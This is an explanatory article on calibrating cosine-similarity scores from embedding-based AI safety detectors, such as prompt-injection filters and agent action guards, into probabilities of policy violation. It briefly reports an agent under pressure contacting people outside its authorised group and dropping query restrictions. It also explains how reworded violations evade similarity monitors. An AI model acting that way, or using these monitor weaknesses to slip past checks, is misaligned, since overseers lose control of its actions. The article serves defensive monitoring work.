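# Can cosine similarity scores be calibrated into probabilities of policy violation?

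## How a similarity detector works and what calibration means

A similarity detector is a safety filter that decides whether to raise an alarm based on how similar two texts are. Some companies use one to compare each message sent to a chatbot with a list of forbidden requests. Others use one to check the actions of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email account or a database. The detector compares each proposed action with a written rule, known violations, or an instruction that a person approved. In both cases, the comparison produces a single number, usually a cosine similarity, and a fixed cutoff determines whether that number triggers an alarm.

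The score measures how closely two texts resemble each other. It usually falls between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the action breaks the policy. A probability is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens, and statisticians have methods for converting arbitrary scores into calibrated probabilities using labelled cases. It is less clear whether those methods work here, because a violation depends on the action and the rule rather than on how similar the texts are.

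### From text to cosine

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a trained model assigns to a text so that software can compare texts by geometry. Real embeddings hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model assigns a rule the vector (3, 4) and a message the vector (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, by Pythagoras. The cosine similarity is the first result divided by the product of the lengths, 24/25 = 0.96. In general:

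cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A third text with the vector (6, 8) scores exactly 1 against the rule because the two vectors point the same way, even though the text's vector is twice as long. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to the rule's vector and scores 0, and (−3, −4) scores −1. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which 1 means maximum similarity, 0 means no correlation and −1 means complete opposition. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, product documentation from the software company API7, goes further and describes a score of 1 as identical meaning.

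A cosine of 1 means that the embedding model gave two texts the same direction, which doesn't guarantee that they have the same meaning. Which texts share a direction depends on how the model's developers trained it. In practice, unrelated texts often score above 0 because many models crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy).

### Close to a violation, or far from an instruction

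One design flags an input when it is too similar to something prohibited. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to do this for malicious prompts. The operator collects known attacks from public repositories and test exercises, embeds them, and stores the vectors. The detector embeds each new prompt with the same model, compares it with the stored vectors, and flags it if the similarity passes a threshold. The operator adjusts the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable in that setting. The stored texts, called exemplars, can be past attacks, invented examples, or sentences from a written policy.

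With several exemplars there are several cosines, and the detector needs one score. The common choice is the largest. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), a defence against prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training, a query counts as a match if at least one stored attack exceeds the threshold, which is the same as requiring the maximum to exceed it:

S(x) = max over i of cos(x, eᵢ)

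where x is the new text and e₁, e₂ and so on are the exemplars. A message that scores 0.31, 0.74 and 0.52 against three exemplars gets 0.74, and the two weaker comparisons drop out. One consequence is easy to overlook. Adding an exemplar can raise a text's score but never lower it, so an operator who extends the list and keeps the threshold will get at least as many alarms as before, on harmless traffic too.

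Detectors that use other similarity measures also take maxima. The guardrail in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) uses three word-overlap scores instead of embeddings and takes the maximum of each over ten retrieved records. A small classifier then combines the three maxima, which can each come from a different record, into one score.

The other design stores approved text and flags new text that differs too much from it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard of this type in a working system. The guard checks whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction. It defines drift as 1 minus the cosine and fires when drift exceeds 0.4, or equivalently when the cosine falls below 0.60.

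*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a running agent. The system repairs failed agent runs. One of its checks embeds the agent's current intent (the task plus any repair guidance) and its current action, then scores how dissimilar the two are. The check allows the least dissimilarity for destructive actions and the most for steps that only gather information. It uses a moving average over recent steps so that a single exploratory step doesn't set off an alarm, and a second language model has to confirm high-risk alarms.

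API7's product offers both designs at once. It refuses a message that scores at or above one threshold against any forbidden example, even if the message also matches a permitted example. It also refuses a message that scores below another threshold against every permitted example.

A detector that uses a list of known violations misses any violation that resembles nothing on the list. A drift check misses violations that stay close to the approved wording, and it also stops permitted actions that look unusual.

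*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented detector for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. At each step, MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt, such as a request to summarise the material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the material rather than the user. MELON writes each call as a short line of text, embeds it, and raises an alarm if any call in the ordinary run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any call stored from the neutral runs. For an email, the line contains only the recipient, so two emails to the same address count as the same call even if their contents differ.

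| Detector | What it compares | When it sounds the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| API7, forbidden examples | message and examples | cosine at or above 0.47 for any example |
| Zhu and colleagues | tool calls from two runs | cosine above 0.8 for any pair |
| API7, permitted examples | message and examples | cosine below 0.3 for every example |
| Guard audited by Frias | rewritten and original instruction | cosine below 0.60 |
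| Zhao and colleagues | action and current intent | dissimilarity above 0.35 (destructive), 0.55 (information-gathering) or 0.50 (other) |

None of these thresholds is a probability. API7 measured its 0.47 threshold for one embedding model so that two test requests would fall on opposite sides, and it warns that the value is not a recommendation. *SHIELD* (2026), a defence against prompts that exhaust a model's computing resources, takes the maximum similarity to a database of known attacks and sets its threshold at 0.6. Its developers chose that value because it kept harmless prompts in a 100-prompt validation set from triggering the filter. A threshold chosen this way can work well for deciding whether to flag a prompt, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is at a score of 0.6 or 0.7.

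### Three emails and a label

For example, a company might have the rule "do not send customer records outside the company" and an agent that writes emails. The detector embeds each outgoing email and compares it with the rule. Three emails will serve as test cases.

- The outsider email reads "Here are the customer records you asked for" and goes to someone at another firm.
- The colleague email has the same text and the same attachment, and goes to someone in the next office.
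- The reworded email also goes to the other firm. It reads "Spreadsheet attached, everyone who bought from us since spring, with their phone numbers", and shares almost no vocabulary with the rule.

The outsider email and the reworded email break the rule, but the colleague email does not. If the detector embeds only the body, the outsider and colleague emails have identical vectors and identical cosines. Including the address makes the vectors differ, but the size of the difference depends on how the model encodes an email address, while the rule depends on whether the address belongs to the company. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* makes the same point about its own guardrail, which computes the score from the retrieved records and the reply, while authorization depends on the task and the policy. The reworded email poses the opposite problem, since it may well score lower than the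 harmless colleague email. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* has a test category for such cases, the "divergent" attempt, which pursues a forbidden goal in unrelated words.

Let the label Y be 1 if the email is a policy violation and 0 if it is permitted. In the running example, the company's data-protection officer assigns the label after reading the message, opening the attachment and looking up the recipient. The officer also decides awkward cases, such as a contractor with a company address. In research, the labeller may be a team of annotators, a language model or a script. In Frias's audit, it was a single annotator. A calibrated probability is the probability that a particular labelling procedure would mark the email as a violation, so the same number can be wrong if the labeller changes.

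*MELON* shows how much a detector's measured error rate depends on the labelling procedure. On ordinary tasks without any attack, the detector raised nine alarms, which gave it a false-positive rate of 9.28%. Zhu and colleagues inspected the nine and found that in each the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. They argue that these are real security risks and that the alarms were justified. Labelling the cases their way would reduce the number of false positives from nine to zero without changing any of the similarity scores.

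The violation rate also depends on what is labelled. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that selects and contacts people, in fifteen runs under sustained pressure. In two runs the agent contacted people outside the authorised group. In all fifteen it made at least one database query that dropped an authorised restriction. Labelling completed actions therefore gives a violation rate of 13% of runs, and labelling queries gives 100%. Before anyone computes a probability for the email rule, the officer has to decide whether a draft that the agent never sends counts as a violation.

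### What a calibrated probability is

Write S for the cosine score of an email and g for a calibration map, a function that takes a score and returns a number between 0 and 1. The output g(S) is a calibrated probability if, for every value p that the map gives out,

P(Y = 1 | g(S) = p) = p.

Calibration means that, for example, 30% of the emails to which the map assigns 0.3 are violations. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition for classifiers in general and traces the idea to weather forecasting. It reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts that gave it a 40 to 49% chance, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. No single forecast could have shown this, just as one harmless email does not refute a probability of 0.9.

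Calibration is also defined relative to a population. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) includes this in its formal definition, in which a predictor is calibrated "under the distribution" from which the cases come. A map that is calibrated for a sales department's outgoing mail may therefore not be calibrated for the legal department's.

Calibration lets an operator calculate a threshold from how bad each kind of error is. The same paper gives the example of an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one in the rain. Given a calibrated forecast, a person should take the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 10%, the point at which the two expected losses are equal. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general rule that the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm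 and a miss. If the company judges a leak to be nine times as bad as a needlessly delayed email, the agent should hold every email whose probability of being a leak is 0.1 or more. A raw cosine score doesn't allow this calculation, so the operator has to find a workable cutoff by trial on labelled data, and search again when the losses change.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

An invented set of 1,000 emails shows how the usual measures work. The officer has labelled all of them, and 106 are violations, so the base rate is 10.6%. The map outputs only three values, to keep the arithmetic short.

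| Probability from the map | Emails | Violations | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the predicted probability. If the map is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the middle point lies above it and the other two lie below. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains that the ECE is the average gap between predicted probability and observed share across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. For the table, the ECE is 0.80×0.03 + 0.15×0.10 + 0.05×0.20 = 0.049.

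When violations are rare, ECE mostly measures the map's error on harmless mail. The total here is only about five percentage points, but the map is wrong by twenty points on the fifty emails in the last row, which are the ones the agent would hold back. Those emails add just 0.010 to the total because there are so few of them.

Real maps produce continuous values, which the analyst has to sort into bins before computing ECE. Silva Filho and colleagues show that wide bins lose information, while narrow ones hold too few cases to estimate a share. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that a slight change in one prediction can push it into another bin and change the metric abruptly. With a single bin, ECE compares only the average prediction with the base rate, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

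A detector can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Suppose the map outputs 0.106 for every email, and 10.6% of the emails are violations. The map is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the agent no reason to hold one email rather than another. Lane gives the same example with a 50% forecast for evenly split classes.

The constant forecast lacks discrimination, which is how well a score ranks violations above permitted cases. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) treats discrimination as the distance between the predictions and the overall average, which is zero for the constant forecast. A more common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted case, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the constant forecast and 0.87 for the three-value map.

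AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing the map's three values with the observed shares, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.60, reduces the ECE on these emails to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.87. A model can also rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a model that orders patients correctly by risk but overstates the risk of every one. It cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

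The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, reflects both qualities, and lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.095, and the uncorrected three-value map scores 0.068 even though it is miscalibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues show how to split the Brier score into calibration loss, which a better map can remove, and refinement loss, which remains under any map because violations and permitted cases share the same scores. For the three-value map, calibration loss is 0.004 and refinement loss is 0.064.

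The outsider and colleague emails contribute to the second part. They have the same cosine, so any map from cosine to probability gives them the same probability. If 60% of the emails with that cosine are violations, the calibrated probability for both is 0.6.

An agent has to act, and for that the operator sets a threshold and counts what happens. Three rates describe the outcome.

- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases that the detector flags.
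- Recall is the share of violations that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations.

If the agent holds only the emails in the last row of the table, it holds 30 of the 106 violations (a recall of 28%) and 20 of the 894 permitted emails (a false-positive rate of 2.2%), so its precision is 60%. If it also holds the emails in the middle row, recall rises to 85%, but the false-positive rate rises to 12.3% and precision falls to 45%.

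These rates can worsen even as AUROC improves, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested a classifier for prompt injections with and without access to the user's request. Access raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut recall from 20.1% to 9.0% at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs. The drop in recall matters more for a filter that has to run on every tool output.

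### Where a conversion can fail

A trustworthy probability of violation therefore requires a score that carries information about violation, as well as a formula that turns cosines into numbers between 0 and 1. If permitted and forbidden emails have the same distribution of cosines, the best calibrated map assigns every email the same probability, and no statistical method can improve on it.

If the score carries information about violations, someone still has to fit a curve that converts it into a probability. This requires labelled violations, which are scarce in most companies, and a choice about the curve's shape. Platt scaling, for instance, assumes an S-shape.

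The map from scores to probabilities must also hold for emails outside the labelled set, and *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it will. Calibration concerns the outcome given the score, while discrimination concerns the score given the outcome, so a change in the mix of cases can affect one without affecting the other. A detector that still ranks emails as well as before may give the wrong probabilities once the company changes its embedding model, rewrites the rule, or starts sending a different kind of mail.

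## Why a raw cosine value has no fixed meaning

A cosine is informative only when compared with the cosines the same model gives unrelated texts. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion thread about a model from the E5 family of text embedders, a user posted scores for unrelated words. "Armadillo" and "read" scored 0.79, "beautiful" and "wound" scored 0.85, and a string of random letters scored 0.82 against "here". Unrelated texts average 0.02 under all-MiniLM-L6, another embedding model. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would match the random letters to "here" under the E5 model, but almost certainly not under all-MiniLM-L6.

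### The expected cosine of unrelated texts

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen texts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applies it to single words in context and gives an example. Two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are nearly identical if the model spreads its vectors evenly over all directions, but they are less alike than an average random pair if random words have an average cosine of 0.99.

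A simple model shows where a high average can come from. Suppose that every embedding e is the sum of a vector m, which is the same for all texts, and a part n that depends on the text. Assume that n averages to zero, that it is independent between unrelated texts, and that its average squared length is v. For two unrelated texts,

e₁ · e₂ = |m|² + m · n₁ + m · n₂ + n₁ · n₂

The last three terms average to zero, so the average dot product is |m|². By the same reasoning, the average squared length of an embedding is |m|² + v. If the variance is spread over many dimensions, lengths differ little from text to text, and so

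expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + v)

With |m|² = 3 and v = 1, this gives 0.75, so an email about the canteen menu would score around 0.75 against the rule on customer records. If the operator subtracts m from every embedding first, only n₁ · n₂ remains and the expected cosine is about 0.

If the text-dependent parts of two related texts' embeddings have a cosine of r, the raw cosine is about (|m|² + rv) / (|m|² + v), which is 0.75 + 0.25r in the example. A pair with r = 0.8 scores 0.95. Scores range from 0.75 for an unrelated pair to 1 for an identical pair.

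Many embedding models scale their output to length 1. For these models |m|² + v = 1, and the expected cosine of two random texts is the squared length of the mean embedding. An operator can therefore measure anisotropy by embedding a sample of ordinary texts, averaging the vectors and squaring the length of the average. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the mean vectors of 38 embedding models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, giving average cosines of 0.04 to 0.74. They deliberately added models with long mean vectors, so the sample is weak evidence of how common high values are.

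Parupudi (2026) measured the average cosine directly for nineteen models in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. The results for seven of them give an idea of the range.

| Model | Trained to compare texts? | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.572 | 15.0% |
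| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| multilingual-E5-large | yes | 0.707 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | 0.4% |

Some embedding models in current use are therefore still strongly anisotropic, while others hardly are. With E5-large, the average pair of unrelated texts would pass the guard that Frias audited, which uses a cutoff of 0.60.

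Cosine scores tend to be even higher for models trained only to predict missing words. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compares four such Turkish models, for which random sentence pairs have average cosine similarities between 0.78 and 0.98.

The baseline can also move while the model stays the same. Many recent embedding models accept a short instruction before the text, such as a request to classify it. Ren and colleagues found that a classification instruction lengthened the mean vector of multilingual-e5-large-instruct from 0.849 to 0.926. Squaring those lengths gives average cosines of 0.72 and 0.86, so editing the instruction can shift scores by more than the gap between some thresholds. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found a similar sensitivity in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* using IsoScore, which measures from 0 to 1 how evenly variance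 is spread over all directions. The IsoScore of gte-Qwen2 was 0.078 with search-query instructions and 0.005 with classification instructions.

### Rogue dimensions

A shared mean vector raises all scores by roughly the same amount. The distortion is worse when a few dimensions are both large and variable, because those dimensions then determine which pairs look similar.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such dimensions by splitting the cosine into one contribution per dimension. Dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and the contributions add up to the cosine. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of words from Wikipedia in four language models with 768 dimensions each. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In its last layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others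 averaged about −0.08. The paper calls such dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions".

The researchers point out that a dimension with a huge but constant value would add a constant to every cosine without changing how pairs rank. So they removed the top dimensions and checked how well the remaining cosines predicted the original ones. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, removing one dimension reduced the squared correlation to 0.05, and most of the pairs that had ranked as most similar no longer did. With Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the squared correlation stayed at 0.998.

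The rogue dimensions also correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation, and they affected the cosine much more than they affected the models' predictions. If a detector inherits such a dimension, punctuation could give a harmless email a higher score than a leak.

Parupudi's results suggest that this is mainly a problem for general language models that haven't been trained to compare texts. The study tested how closely rankings from cosine and eighteen other formulas matched human labels on seven datasets of sentence pairs. For the nine of nineteen models whose largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative formula beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation. For the other ten, the gain was 0.001. Formulas that use the rank order of a vector's entries did especially well in the first group, because a giant entry then counts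 only as the highest rank.

E5-large is one of those ten, despite its baseline of 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower baseline of 0.57, but one dimension accounts for 15% of its variance, and the best alternative outperforms cosine by 0.067. The average cosine of random texts is therefore a good measure of where the scale starts, but a much weaker guide to whether the scores are ordered sensibly.

Cosine scores can also depend on word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used BERT to compare pairs of sentences that contain the same word. For the most common words, experts labelled 54% of pairs as using the word with the same meaning, while a tuned cosine threshold of 0.8 classified 25% that way. On a second dataset, adding word frequency to a linear model of human similarity ratings raised explained variance only from 44.3%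 to 44.6%. These results concern single words in one early model and may not hold for current sentence embeddings. They do illustrate why a single threshold can work badly, since common and rare words need different thresholds.

### Training temperature

E5-large has a high baseline even though its developers trained it to tell texts apart. The likely explanation is a setting in contrastive training, the standard way to make an embedding model. The model receives a batch of texts, each with a partner, such as a question and its answer, and learns to pick the right partner out of the batch. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, give the formula. If aᵢⱼ is the cosine between text i and candidate j, and candidate i is the true partner, the model assigns the partner the probability

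Pᵢ = exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ)

and training minimises −log Pᵢ. The number τ is the temperature.

Adding the same constant to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so Pᵢ doesn't change. Training therefore rewards a gap between the true partner's cosine and those of the wrong candidates, but doesn't determine the overall level of the cosines.

The temperature, τ, determines how large that gap needs to be. Suppose the true partner scores 0.85 and the only wrong candidate scores 0.80. At a temperature of 0.05, the odds in favour of the partner are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. At 0.01 they are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so moving the two scores further apart would barely reduce the loss. Ranking errors also encourage closely spaced scores. When a wrong candidate outscores the true partner by d, the loss at a low temperature is roughly d/τ. Mager and colleagues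 argue that a model that cannot correct the order can still reduce this loss by moving all the scores towards their mean.

Their experiments used images and captions, with a separate encoder for each. Text embedding models usually use the same encoder for both sides, so the size of the effect may differ. But E5's developers give the same explanation for their model. The *e5 large* page on Hugging Face attributes the typical range of 0.7 to 1.0 to a temperature of 0.01. In another thread, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a developer adds that the sentence-transformers models use 0.05 by default, and that 0.01 improved ranking in preliminary experiments.

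Mager and colleagues also found that raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.70 in an image-caption model cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, from 51.9% to 15.5%. A model whose scores fall in a narrow band can be the better choice for a detector.

### Cosines that training leaves open

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus describe a more serious kind of arbitrariness in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They study recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training doesn't use cosines, but practitioners often compute them afterwards to find similar items.

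Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 changes the user to (2/3, 1) and the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Dividing the films' first entries by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would have given −0.8.

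Rescaling can also change how films rank by similarity. A third film, (0, 1), starts with a cosine of 0.71 to the first film, which is higher than the second film's. After the multiplication by 3, its cosine drops to 0.32, which is lower than the second film's. The predictions fit the data equally well before and after rescaling.

In the general case, Steck and colleagues approximate a table X of users and items by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, ADD⁻¹Bᵀ equals ABᵀ, so multiplying A by D and B by D⁻¹ rescales every dimension but leaves the predictions unchanged. Whether training fixes the scaling depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that reduces overfitting. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, any such D is still allowed. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice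 of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, the scaling is fixed and the cosines are unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they do not test this. One remedy they propose is to train on cosine directly, as contrastive training of text embedding models usually does. The loss is then computed from the cosines, so a rescaling that changed the gaps between them would generally change the loss too. The derivation therefore does not show that the cosines of a model like E5-large are arbitrary in this sense, although their overall level still depends on choices such as the temperature. Training on cosine also doesn't guarantee an even spread. E5-Mistral-7B was trained this way, and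 Parupudi still found that other formulas beat cosine on it. The argument applies more strongly to a detector that takes its vectors from a general language model, because that model's training doesn't use the cosine between two texts.

### Centring, whitening and contrastive training

Researchers have tried to remove anisotropy both after training and during it. Centring subtracts the mean embedding from every vector. Whitening also rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance. As described in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), whitening first computes the mean and the covariance matrix C of a sample of embeddings. It then factors C into UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions and Λ holds the variance along each. Finally, it centres the embeddings and rescales them by multiplying each one by UΛ^(−1/2).

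Whitening can hurt performance because some directions carry more useful information than others. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that in six encoders the leading directions accounted for 66 to 69% of the norm before whitening and 9 to 27% after it. The weight moved to directions along which the embeddings hardly vary. Ren and colleagues tested full whitening on five text embedding models, and it lowered each model's average benchmark score by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

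Milder corrections did better. Removing only the direction of the mean vector raised the average score by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the two models with the longest mean vectors, and barely changed it on all-MiniLM-L6, which has little anisotropy to remove. When Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, the rank correlation between cosine and the human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in the nine models with a dominant dimension. It fell by 0.014 in the other ten models, presumably because the removed directions carry real information in those models.

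These small gains from removing the mean fit the simple model above. In that model, subtracting m turns a score of 0.75 + 0.25r into r, which changes every number but preserves the order. Real texts differ somewhat in how far they lie along the mean direction, so subtracting m reorders some pairs.

*SimCSE* (2021) argues that contrastive training eases anisotropy because it pushes unrelated texts apart and spreads the variance more evenly over directions. *KaLM* (2024) proves that the part of the loss covering the wrong candidates can be small only if the average cosine between texts, divided by the temperature, is also small. But a uniform rise in all cosines lowers the part for the true partner by exactly as much as it raises the part for the wrong candidates, so the total loss stays the same. Contrastive training can therefore spread the variance well and still leave a high baseline cosine,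 as it did for E5-large.

### Whether an anisotropic score can be calibrated

A cosine score may still support a probability even if unrelated texts get 0.75. However, *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a method for finding causal links in personal data, argues that if unrelated items score 0.75 and real links score 0.95, no threshold separates them across millions of items.

Whether that is true depends on the spread of the scores, which the two averages don't measure. If both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.85 is five standard deviations from either average and misclassifies about one pair in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same threshold misclassifies 16% of each group.

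The number of comparisons matters too. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, so even the tiny error rate in the first case would produce about 140,000 false links if almost all pairs are unrelated. Centring would not reduce that number. In the simple model, it moves the averages to 0 and 0.8, the standard deviation to 0.08 and the threshold to 0.4, so the same 140,000 unrelated pairs still score above the threshold.

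The general rule is that a distortion does no harm to calibration if it preserves order. Let h be any strictly increasing function, such as the one that squeezes r into 0.75 + 0.25r. Then

P(Y = 1 | h(S) = h(s)) = P(Y = 1 | S = s)

because knowing h(S) is the same as knowing S. A calibration map fitted to the squeezed scores can give each email the same probability as a map fitted to the original ones, and AUROC is the same for both. There is a practical limit, which is that the software has to keep enough decimal places. Under GPT-2, where random pairs average 0.996, rounding to two decimals would make many different scores equal.

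Parupudi tested something close to this. The nineteen formulas put their scores on very different scales, and the standard deviation of their mean squared errors was 0.052 before any correction. Fitting one order-preserving curve per formula on held-out data reduced it to 0.0025. The spread narrowed for every model, with or without a dominant dimension. This shows that a curve can correct the scale, but the datasets were labeled for similarity, paraphrase and logical entailment, so the results don't measure how well cosine predicts policy violations.

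An order-preserving calibration curve cannot separate violating emails from harmless ones with the same cosine, because it gives them the same probability. It also cannot correct a bad ranking. If a rogue dimension makes the cosine rank emails by their punctuation, the curve can only convert each score into the share of emails at that score that are violations, and that share may be almost the same at every score.

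When two groups of emails have overlapping cosines, their embeddings may still contain the information needed to separate them. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two vectors for each sentence, the average of its word vectors and the vector of a special summary token. In one model, Electra, the two were almost at right angles, yet they did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine misses because it treats all dimensions alike. They studied models without similarity training, so cosine may miss less in a dedicated embedding model. Still, a classifier trained on the full vectors might separate groups of emails that have the same cosines. It could not separate emails with identical vectors,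 such as the outsider and colleague emails without their addresses.

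## Fitting a curve from cosine to probability

Converting a cosine into a probability requires a sample of labelled emails and a family of curves to choose from. The operator first freezes everything that affects the score: the embedding model, any instruction placed before the text, the list of exemplars and the rule for combining several cosines into one. The data-protection officer then labels a separate sample of emails, the calibration set. Software fits a curve, called the calibration map, to the scores and labels, and the operator tests it on other labelled emails that were not used in the fit.

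The calibration set should not contain the exemplars. A stored leak has a cosine of 1 with itself, so including stored leaks as labelled violations would fit the curve to a score that new leaks almost never reach. Platt (1999) had a similar problem when he fitted probabilities to the scores of support vector machines, a type of classifier whose output has no fixed scale. Training gives many of the training cases a score of exactly 1, which is unlikely for new data. Lecture slides on his paper, *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, list two remedies. One holds back 30% of the data for fitting the curve. The other trains on two thirds of the data and fits the curve on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third is held out once. Similarly, a company with few known leaks could score each stored leak against all the others.

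### Platt scaling

Platt's map is an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

Here s is the cosine, a sets how steep the curve is and b shifts it sideways. The curve passes through 0.5 at s = −b/a. The software chooses a and b to minimise the log loss over the calibration set,

L = −Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the target for email i. The obvious targets are 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted email, but Platt used slightly milder ones. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give them as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for violations and 1/(N₋ + 2) for permitted cases, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 20 violations and 180 permitted emails, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005.

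The smoothing matters most when the sample is small and a single threshold separates violations from permitted emails. Suppose every labelled violation scores above 0.68 and every permitted email scores below it. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always has a lower loss, so the fitted curve approaches a vertical step that gives every email a probability of 0 or 1. With a target of 0.955 for violations, a probability of 0.9999 has a higher loss than 0.955, so the best slope is finite.

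Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which uses one case's target for every case when it computes the loss. On one of their two test datasets, Platt's procedure averaged 589 numerical overflows even after they fixed the bug, and their replacement had none. An operator should therefore use a maintained library rather than copy Platt's pseudocode.

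### When the S-curve is exactly right

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, derive Platt's curve from an assumption about the scores. Suppose the cosines of violations follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, those of permitted emails follow one with mean μ₀, and both have the same variance σ². If the two classes are equally large, the odds of a violation at cosine s are the ratio of the two densities. The squared terms in s cancel, which leaves

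odds = exp[ ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) · (s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) ]

and turning odds into a probability gives Platt's formula. The slope is the difference between the means divided by the variance, and the midpoint is halfway between the means.

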